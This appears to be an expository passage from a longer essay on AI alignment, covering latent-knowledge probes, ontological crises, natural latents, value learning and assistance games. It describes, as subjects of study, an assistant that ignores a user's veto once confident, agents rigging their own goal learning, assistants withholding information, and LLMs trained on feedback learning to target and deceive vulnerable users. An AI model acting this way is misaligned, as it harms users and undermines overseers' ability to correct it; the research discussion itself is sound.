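That error rate matters if the score becomes a goal. Suppose the health assistant has an equally good probe for "this plan improves the user's health" and considers 1,000 plans, 10 of which would improve the user's health. The probe passes 5 of the good plans and about 10 of the 990 bad ones, so two thirds of the plans it passes are bad. The real result would probably be worse, because choosing the highest-scoring plans also selects for the probe's errors, as it did with the fitness reward.

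### Asking the model instead

Probes are useful only if they reveal something that the model's answers don't. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reported that when a language model acts as a judge, probes give more accurate judgements than the model's own verdicts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* and mostly found the opposite. In each of 12 models, with between 1.2 and 14.8 billion parameters, they used 50 labelled questions to calculate a direction in the hidden states for correct answers. On three tests of knowledge, the direction did worse than the model's best output in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. It beat a weaker way of getting answers from the model in 34 of the 36, so some apparent hidden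 knowledge may only reflect a bad way of asking.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. There the direction outperformed the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. This result is the most relevant to the diamond, because a model that has learned from human writing can repeat a popular error while its activations still indicate the truth. The advantage disappeared in the twelfth model, Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the written answers of larger models come to match the truth. That is encouraging for popular misconceptions, because people already know the correct answers and can train models on them, but nobody has the answers for a theft that no viewer could detect.

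On ordinary questions, asking a strong model what it believes is now nearly as good as studying its responses. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from many responses, then measured how much of the predictive value a single question could recover. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of it. Weaker models were much worse at summarising their own beliefs.

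Models are much worse at reporting that someone has interfered with them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 models while they were still writing their answers. In every model, the text after the change became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, so something in the network had registered it. Almost none of the models said that their answer had been changed. When one did mention something odd, it wrongly attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. A designer who wants to know about a hacked wristband should therefore monitor this surprise as well as the assistant's replies, although a rise in it doesn't show what has gone wrong.

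## Keeping the goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects its model uses to describe the world. When the ontology changes, the agent can lose the ability to work out what its goal requires. For example, a designer may find a direction inside one network that represents "true" or "healthy", but that direction may mean nothing in the next version. Even an agent that nobody retrains keeps learning and may replace the categories its goal refers to.

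An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms that its new model of the world lacks. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmer has defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not include atoms at all. The utility function then depends on information the model doesn't provide, and the agent can't make plans until the goal is reinterpreted. A goal about observations would avoid the crisis, since the agent's sensors stay the same whatever it believes, but de Blanc wants the goal to concern the environment itself.

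### Translating the goal through a map

De Blanc's idea is to leave the old utility function U alone and translate each new state into the old terms. The translation is a map φ that gives, for each new state x, the probability that it corresponds to each old state y. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(x) = Σ_y φ(y | x) · U(y)

The map should depend on how the two models work and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, de Blanc searches at the same time for a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. A pair of maps is good if each model can stand in for the other in two ways:

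- Actions: translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction.
- Observations: the old model, applied to a translated state, should predict nearly the same sensor readings as the new model does, and vice versa.

In symbols, with T for a model's table of what an action does and A for its table of what the agent will observe, the aim is

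ψ T_old φ ≈ T_new and φ T_new ψ ≈ T_old, for every action

A_old φ ≈ A_new and A_new ψ ≈ A_old

De Blanc measures each gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which is zero when Q equals P and becomes large when something likely under P is very unlikely under Q. The best maps have the smallest total divergence.

In his test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the second column below. The last two columns apply this map to the original goal and to one that de Blanc doesn't discuss, standing in the third cell.

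| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over to the new corridor without ambiguity. With the other goal, standing in the third cell, the agent will walk to the fourth cell. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the cell next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different cells, and the map matches the old third cell to the new fourth because one step right from either leads to the end. The designer may have meant the third cell from the left, but the agent could not learn this from either model.

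De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. If the agent is in the new middle cell, the round trip gives that cell a probability of only 28% and each of its neighbours about 36%.

### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the search becomes impractical when there are many. It also assumes that the agent's sensors, possible actions and the length of a time step stay the same.

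In the LessWrong discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader thought it highly premature to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open. Another asked why the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The choice matters because a different measure could produce a different map, which would give the agent a different goal.

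A later commenter on LessWrong had two quibbles. The smaller one was that the agent shouldn't normally have to construct the map, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities as well as a new limit on them. This seems right for most scientific discoveries. An agent that finds a fifth cell will probably also find out where it is. But knowing the cell's location wouldn't settle whether the goal was "third from the left" or "next to the right end".

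The larger quibble was that a correct map can still give the wrong utility. Suppose the health assistant rates fitness from 0 to 9, with utility equal to the rating, and then adopts a better test that runs from 0 to 99. The obvious map drops the last digit. The assistant will then be indifferent between 50 and 59, but will value the step from 59 to 60 as much as a whole step on the old scale. The designer would surely prefer a smooth utility such as x/10 − 0.45, which has the same average over each group of ten scores as before. Another reader replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic and so can change gradually from one state to the next. They can, but his criterion doesn't take into account whether the resulting utility is smooth.

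The commenter proposed giving the agent preferences about utility functions, such as that they be smooth, symmetrical and simple. The agent would choose the function it most preferred among those that kept the old averages. Somebody would still have to supply those preferences. If a designer makes an agent cautious about losing money and the agent later discovers a resource nobody had thought of, the old goal doesn't determine how cautious to be with that resource.

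### The diamond maximiser

De Blanc's agent switches to a new ontology. Another LessWrong commenter objected that many agents could never do this. If the designer defines the agent's beliefs and its utility over the same set of possible worlds, the agent can't consider a world outside that set. When it encounters surprising evidence, it will either become more and more confused or find some world in the set that accounts for the evidence. Its utility function will still apply, but may no longer correspond to anything the designer had in mind.

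In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify a hypothetical agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because its definition seems precise: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Ordinary AIXI can't have this goal. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its input, and there is no general rule for finding carbon in an arbitrary program. Arbital's *Ontology identification* therefore considers a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes made of classical atoms. The designer knows the format of these simulations. For example, if each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to, the utility function can count the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours.

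The real universe has nuclei and quantum effects, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it. The simplest atomic universe that fits the experimental evidence contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent will conclude that it is seeing a simulation, and will try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside. It isn't obvious what the agent would do to our universe.

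Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses doesn't help unless the utility function can find carbon in them. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, where its utility function finds no type-6 objects and returns some constant c. If its actions don't affect which kind of universe it is in, the expected utility of an action a is

0.999 · c + 0.001 · E[diamond | a, atoms are fundamental]

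The first term is the same for every action, so the agent plans only for the remaining 0.1%. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent that doesn't care about quantum universes behaves exactly like one that doesn't believe in them.

The common-sense response is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing the same goal. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding but offers no formula for it. Carbon-14 is a borderline case, because it has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, so whoever translates the goal has to decide part of what the agent will value. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts that human minds have.

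Medicine has harder cases. Suppose a designer tells the health assistant to lower the user's cholesterol when its model has only a single number for cholesterol. Later the model distinguishes LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, from HDL cholesterol, which tends to be low in people who develop the disease. A map like de Blanc's would combine the two numbers to recover the old total, and the assistant would keep lowering both. This preserves the goal as written, but a designer who had known the difference would have asked the assistant to lower only LDL.

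The agent could ask its programmers in cases like these, which is probably the best policy for a product. But it has to identify them in the new model, and if its definition of them also refers to carbon atoms, the same problem arises.

These problems can arise long before an agent discovers any new physics. A practical agent would model the world at several levels rather than atom by atom, reasoning about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. Quite early on, it may find a more efficient way to represent something, and that is enough to disconnect a goal from the old representation. The health assistant could have this problem the first time it found a better way to summarise the wristband's data.

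### Easier and harder changes

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. The first three problems in the table are changes in the level of detail, ordered from easiest to hardest, and the other two are changes of context.

| Kind of change | Example | What the agent needs |
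|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A "bridge law" that connects the old term with a new one |
| Multiple realisability | Different patterns of brain activity all count as pain | More evidence, and sometimes a theory of what the cases have in common |
| Incommensurability | "Mass" in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | An understanding of both theories, because no bridge law connects the terms |
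| Environmental context | An agent that drives people to work learns how large the universe is | A way to decide whether the wider setting matters to the goal |
| Social context | "Person" in a society with slavery, and in one without it | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

The same goal can move from one row to another. Temperature is an easy case when molecules explain heat, but Pärnpuu expects that a move to quantum physics will require a wider understanding of the theory. A designer therefore can't permanently classify a goal as easy.

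When the environment changes, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent run simulations with the old model and the new one, and keep whichever brings more success. For example, a program that writes text using only letters will produce more human-like text once its model includes punctuation. The test works here because the program can compare its output with real human writing. If the agent has to estimate its success from its own model, as the health assistant would, the test will select the model that makes the agent look more successful. Pärnpuu recognises part of this danger, and warns that an evaluation that has gone wrong might still produce results, but skewed ones.

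A crisis that goes badly may be hard to notice. In a 2011 typology that Pärnpuu reproduces, Stuart Armstrong rated an AI that can no longer understand the world as no danger at all. He rated an AI that still has something like its old goal, with a lot of noise added, as the most dangerous, because people would find the change difficult to detect. He gave a low danger rating to an AI that has lost all influence over its own utility, but commenters objected that it might still gather resources in case it turned out to have some influence. The diamond maximiser plans for its remaining 0.1% in much the same way.

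### Natural latents

Another approach is to choose a concept at the start that any adequate later model is bound to contain. John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, has worked out with David Lorell which concepts have this property. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who could equally be one agent before and after it changes its model. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

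1. Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.)

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any small portion of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion reveals almost nothing about another portion well away from it.

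The theorem applies to any latent variable of Bob's that also satisfies mediation, which means that it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, because it can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. That makes it part of what they have in common, all of which Bob's latent must include. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially accounts for what the two share, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be computed from each of them alone.

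This suggests that de Blanc's temperature goal would work better if it defined temperature as what separate portions of a gas have in common. A designer can expect a quantum model to contain that too, whereas a definition in terms of moving atoms fails when the atoms disappear from the model.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the error in mediation for Bob's latent, and ε_red the error in redundancy for Alice's. Then

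H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches will agree unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε_med is zero. Someone whose model contains only the coin's bias can therefore work out Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

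### What the theorem leaves out

Many of the things a designer cares about don't meet the theorem's conditions. In the earlier health assistant example, the user had a 5% chance of an infection, and both a raised pulse and a message about a sore throat were evidence of one. The initial uncertainty about the infection is 0.29 bits. On average, one night's pulse reading reduces it only to 0.20 bits, and one message only to 0.21. Twice the larger error is about 0.43 bits, which is more than the initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A permanent heart problem comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because a hundred nights of pulse readings in spring and a hundred in autumn might each reveal it almost exactly. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way.

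The theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and has no error term for disagreement. This is a problem because agents usually replace a model when its predictions are wrong. The theorem allows the models to disagree about everything else, so the designer should tie the goal to a part of the world that the old model already predicts very well. Even there, agreement may be inexact, as with classical and quantum physics, which agree only approximately about a warm gas.

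An agent that knows a translation exists also has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that working out which words refer to which latents is still hard. There may be a great many candidates, since grey dogs with three legs share features just as dogs in general do. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone values a particular natural latent. It would help an agent find "carbon" in a new model of chemistry, but not decide whether to make diamonds out of carbon-14.

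### Results from 2026

A designer who wants to use natural latents first has to find some. A weaker, "stochastic" kind requires only that anyone who knows one observable learns nothing more about the latent from the other. The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* ("∃" means "there exists") notes that this kind is relatively easy to test for in a dataset, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. If the title's claim is true, finding a latent of the weaker kind guarantees that there is also one of the stronger kind, which the translation theorem needs. However, the post's proof of this claim contained a fatal error.

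Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, has now proved the result with the help of language models, in the programming language Lean, which checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values,

total error of the best deterministic latent ≤ C × total error of any stochastic latent

with C = 1771. In the comments, other people reported computer-checked proofs that brought C down to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of observables. The size of C matters in practice. If the stochastic latent has an error of 0.001 bits, a C of 1771 allows an error of 1.8 bits in the deterministic one, more than the whole content of a yes-or-no concept. A C of 96 allows only about 0.1 bits. Lorell expects the true value to be somewhere between 2 and 5.

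Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latents. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters arranged in two groups. A good model has one latent for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. The theory scores a model on a set of points by adding up the information in all the latents that contribute to those points and subtracting the information in the points themselves. A smaller difference is a better score. If two models score perfectly on every set, any concept in one (a latent together with all the more general latents above it) can be computed from the matching concept in the other. The natural latent theorem is the special case with a single latent.

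This comes closer to the multi-level map that the diamond maximiser needs, because a designer could attach a goal to a cluster or to a group. But a good condensation is possible only when one or a few observations are enough to estimate the relevant latents precisely. A cluster's position meets this requirement fairly well, but the user's infection does not, because it can't be estimated precisely from one night's pulse.

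## Leaving the goal to be learned from people

Every method described so far requires the designer to state the goal somehow, if only by pointing to a latent variable. A designer who can't do this might instead give the agent a list of candidate goals, a probability for each, and a rule for what counts as evidence for one goal over another. The agent then learns its goal the same way it learns everything else about the world.

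### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, gave this idea a precise form, starting from an objection to reward. A designer can reward an agent for helping the user, but the help is then only a means to reward, and the agent will drop it on finding a cheaper source. A more careful reward scheme changes which means pay best in the situations the designer foresaw, and leaves the end as it was. Dewey therefore held that better rewards could not repair such an agent. (Like Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, this assumes that an agent trained with rewards will want reward.)

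Dewey's alternative, the value learner, chooses its action by

a = arg maxₐ Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history that might follow, and each U is a candidate utility function. The agent scores h under every candidate, then averages the scores, weighting each candidate by the probability it would give that candidate after seeing everything in h. The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The drone gives a low score to a history in which it flies to an empty office, whatever it believed when it set off, because by the end of that history it would have learned that the owner wanted lunch at home.

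Suppose the health assistant's user may want to run a faster marathon (probability 0.7) or to have sound joints in old age (probability 0.3).

| Plan | Worth if the goal is speed | Worth if the goal is sound joints | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Moderate training | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

The assistant recommends moderate training because it is acceptable on both goals, even though hard training is better on the likelier one. It would switch to hard training if the probability that the user wants speed rose above 0.75. Better still, it could ask the user. If the answer settled the matter, the expected value would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, compared with 0.74 without asking, so asking could add up to 0.14.

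The calculation requires both utility functions to be on the same scale. If the designer had written the speed function with numbers three times as large, hard training would score higher, 2.10 to 1.86. The user's behaviour may give no evidence about the right scale, so the designer has to choose it.

Uncertainty about the goal changes the assistant's behavior only while it can still get evidence. Once there is nothing more to learn, the assistant acts exactly like an agent with one fixed goal, the weighted average 0.7 U₁ + 0.3 U₂.

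### Reading a goal from behaviour

The designer still has to supply P(U | h), the rule for evidence. One source of evidence is what people do. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning: given measurements of somebody's behaviour over time, find the reward function that the person is maximising. Many versions assume that people choose well but with some noise:

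P(a | θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(a; θ) )

θ stands for the person's goal, Q(a; θ) is how good action a is for that goal, and β is how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random.

Suppose the user rests on a day when the assistant had suggested a run. If the goal is speed, running is worth 1 and resting 0; if the goal is sound joints, the values are reversed. With β = 1, a user who wants speed would rest 27% of the time and one who wants sound joints 73% of the time, so the probability that the goal is speed falls from 0.7 to 0.46. With β = 5, it falls below 0.02. How much the assistant infers from one day off therefore depends heavily on how rational the designer assumed the user to be.

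The assistant doesn't observe the rest day either, only a low step count, which would also fit a bicycle ride, a day of flu or a band left in a drawer. To learn the goal, it has to infer the action from the reading, and then what the user wanted from the action. So the goal is another latent variable behind the agent's observations, and it may refer to things that exist only in the user's world model (the pointers problem).

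Users may not know their own goals yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out which films they enjoy. Their early choices are partly experiments, and a system that treats each one as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot watch a person and adopt the goal it infers. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a desire for coffee, but nobody wants the robot to desire coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is also a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot is left on the heat.

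The proposal, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot can therefore earn more reward by learning what the person wants, which gives the person a reason to teach it.

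In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's choice loses 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave like teachers, which breaks the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning that people act as they would alone.

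Russell has based a general approach to safety on this uncertainty. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) explains that a machine that is unsure of our goals has a reason to seek guidance and to let us switch it off. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of helping the user, worth 1, and a 30% chance of harming them, worth −2. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it proposes the plan and accepts a veto from a user who knows whether it would help, the expected value is 0.7.

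This incentive shrinks as the assistant grows more confident. If the user gets one decision in five wrong, accepting vetoes is still worth 0.44 in this example. But if the assistant is more than about 89% sure that the plan will help, it expects to do better by ignoring the user, which is reasonable if its confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

### Playing the game on a larger scale

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning was still too slow for a robot to do while it works, and gives an exact solution for cases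 in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of the game Minecraft without being shown the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block earns both players +1 and each wrong one −1. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead.

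With a simulated builder, the assistant completed about a quarter of the house and cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

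This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from behaviour. But the designers had a collection of houses to train on, and the program could check every block against the true plan. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples of what people mean by health. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. The hidden goals would be written descriptions of tasks, and one language model would play the user while another judged whether the task was done. Somebody would have to write descriptions that cover what real users want, and the judge would have to interpret them correctly.

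*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the person and the assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. The 63% is a worst case, and people and their assistants may usually do better. But the guarantee holds only if both follow the prescribed algorithms, which real users won't do.

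### Goals and mistakes look alike

People make systematic mistakes, and an assistant that treats them as random noise can become confidently wrong. If the user skips ten runs in a row because they struggle to get out of bed, the calculation above with β = 1 reduces the probability that they want speed from 0.7 to about 1 in 9,000, even if they want it very much.

One might hope to learn the user's weaknesses along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The agent sees only the result, π = p(R). Many pairs give the same π. For a user who means to exercise every evening and looks at their phone instead, they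 include:

| Planner | Reward function | Account of the user |
|---|---|---|
| p, with ordinary human weaknesses | R, which values fitness | Wants to be fit but gives in to temptation |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Wants to look at the phone and succeeds |
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
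| −p, which treats every reward as its opposite | −R, which values being unfit | Wants to be unfit and always plans against it |

More observation doesn't help, because all four accounts predict the same actions in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour.

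Choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't identify the true one. Every pair has to contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. The second and third accounts consist of π and a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as any account can be. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple as the first.

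The remaining step is a conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the second and third. The argument is that a sensible account has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture seems likely, but the result is troubling even without it, because simplicity can't distinguish someone's goals from their exact opposites.

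Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. One useful assumption is that users want what they say they want. This has to be assumed because statements are also behaviour, and under the fourth account every statement could be a mistake.

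*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that people's choices and the time they take to choose are together enough to identify the parameters of their reward function. This still depends on a model of how people decide, for example that a slow choice means the options were close. A designer can test that model more easily than a general claim about human rationality, but a distracted user will also choose slowly, even when the options aren't close.

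### When the right goal is not a candidate

A value learner can only choose among the candidate goals it has. If the user wants enough energy to play with their grandchildren, and the only candidates are speed and healthy joints, no amount of evidence will add the missing goal. The assistant will settle on whichever candidate predicts the user's behaviour less badly, and may become so sure of it that ignoring a veto looks worthwhile.

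The designer could reserve some probability for "none of these". But if "none of these" gives every outcome the same value, it doesn't affect which action the assistant chooses, just as the quantum universes didn't affect the diamond maximiser's choices. The designer could instead make "none of these" favour keeping options open and accepting correction, which would make the assistant more cautious, but they would then be writing part of the goal by hand.

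### Influencing the teacher

Dewey's formula scores a history using the beliefs the agent would hold at the end. If the agent can affect which goal it comes to believe is the right one, it may steer towards an easy one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agent have this incentive and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The goal of being a banker yields a reward of 10, and the goal of being a doctor yields 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asks the mother. The child would still ask her even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 whichever goal was right, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

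In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, it gave each goal a probability of one half, so collecting the banker's money had an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for one move. Its score under the doctor goal was −0.1.

Such a learning process is "riggable", because the agent's choice of actions changes what it expects to learn on average. The remedy is to make the goal depend only on facts that the agent can't alter:

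P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Each μ is a possible environment and fixes the probability that each reward function R is the right one. The agent uses its history only to infer which environment it is in. Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can use a counterfactual to convert any learning process to this form, as in Everitt and colleagues' design based on a safe policy. For example, the agent could pursue the goal that someone would have put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on, so it gains nothing by writing its own message.

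The envelope, like the safe-policy design, protects a user from manipulation but misses a genuine change of mind, such as when the user gives up marathons after the assistant's advice reveals a heart condition. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to get a lot right in advance.

In an assistance game, θ is fixed from the start, so the assistant can't gain by changing it. It may still gain by limiting what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) identifies three reasons why even an assistant that shares the person's goal exactly may do this. It may hide bad options because it has no other way to convey what it knows, disguise the options to find out what the person prefers, or simplify a choice for someone who makes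 mistakes.

In their example of the last reason, one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long document shows which option is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. If the person chooses by the noisy rule above with β = 1, they get 3.86 on average with the document and 3.93 with the summary. So the assistant withholds the document, much as a doctor might summarise a blood test. Letting the assistant and the person talk freely removes the first two reasons but not this one. The gain comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes, so an assistant with a poor model of its user might withhold something they needed.

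### People whose preferences change

People's preferences aren't fixed, and an assistant can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant maximises her future satisfaction, its best policy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with the fast food. Alice would then be truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

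Judging each moment by the person's preferences at the time can reward such influence. In another example, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 at first, but he becomes a believer, and each later showing scores +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. Judging everything by his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob starts as a believer, the assistant will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either permitted influence that people would object to or was so cautious that it would have the assistant do nothing in many settings. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

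This danger has appeared in experiments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on typical conversations would probably find nothing. These models were maximising approval, whereas the assistant's reward in an assistance game depends on what the user really wants. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that learning what a particular user wants also reveals how to persuade them.

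The theory of assistance games so far only partly accounts for changing preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. They prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can also change in response to the assistant.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence directly, with one cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift over a period. If the designer can't observe preferences directly, they could compare what the person would choose in the same situation before and after the system acts. The caps would restrain the assistant that talks Alice out of her diet, but they would also restrain one that gradually gets her to enjoy vegetables, unless the designer measures the shift against a baseline that already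 includes the change Alice asked for.

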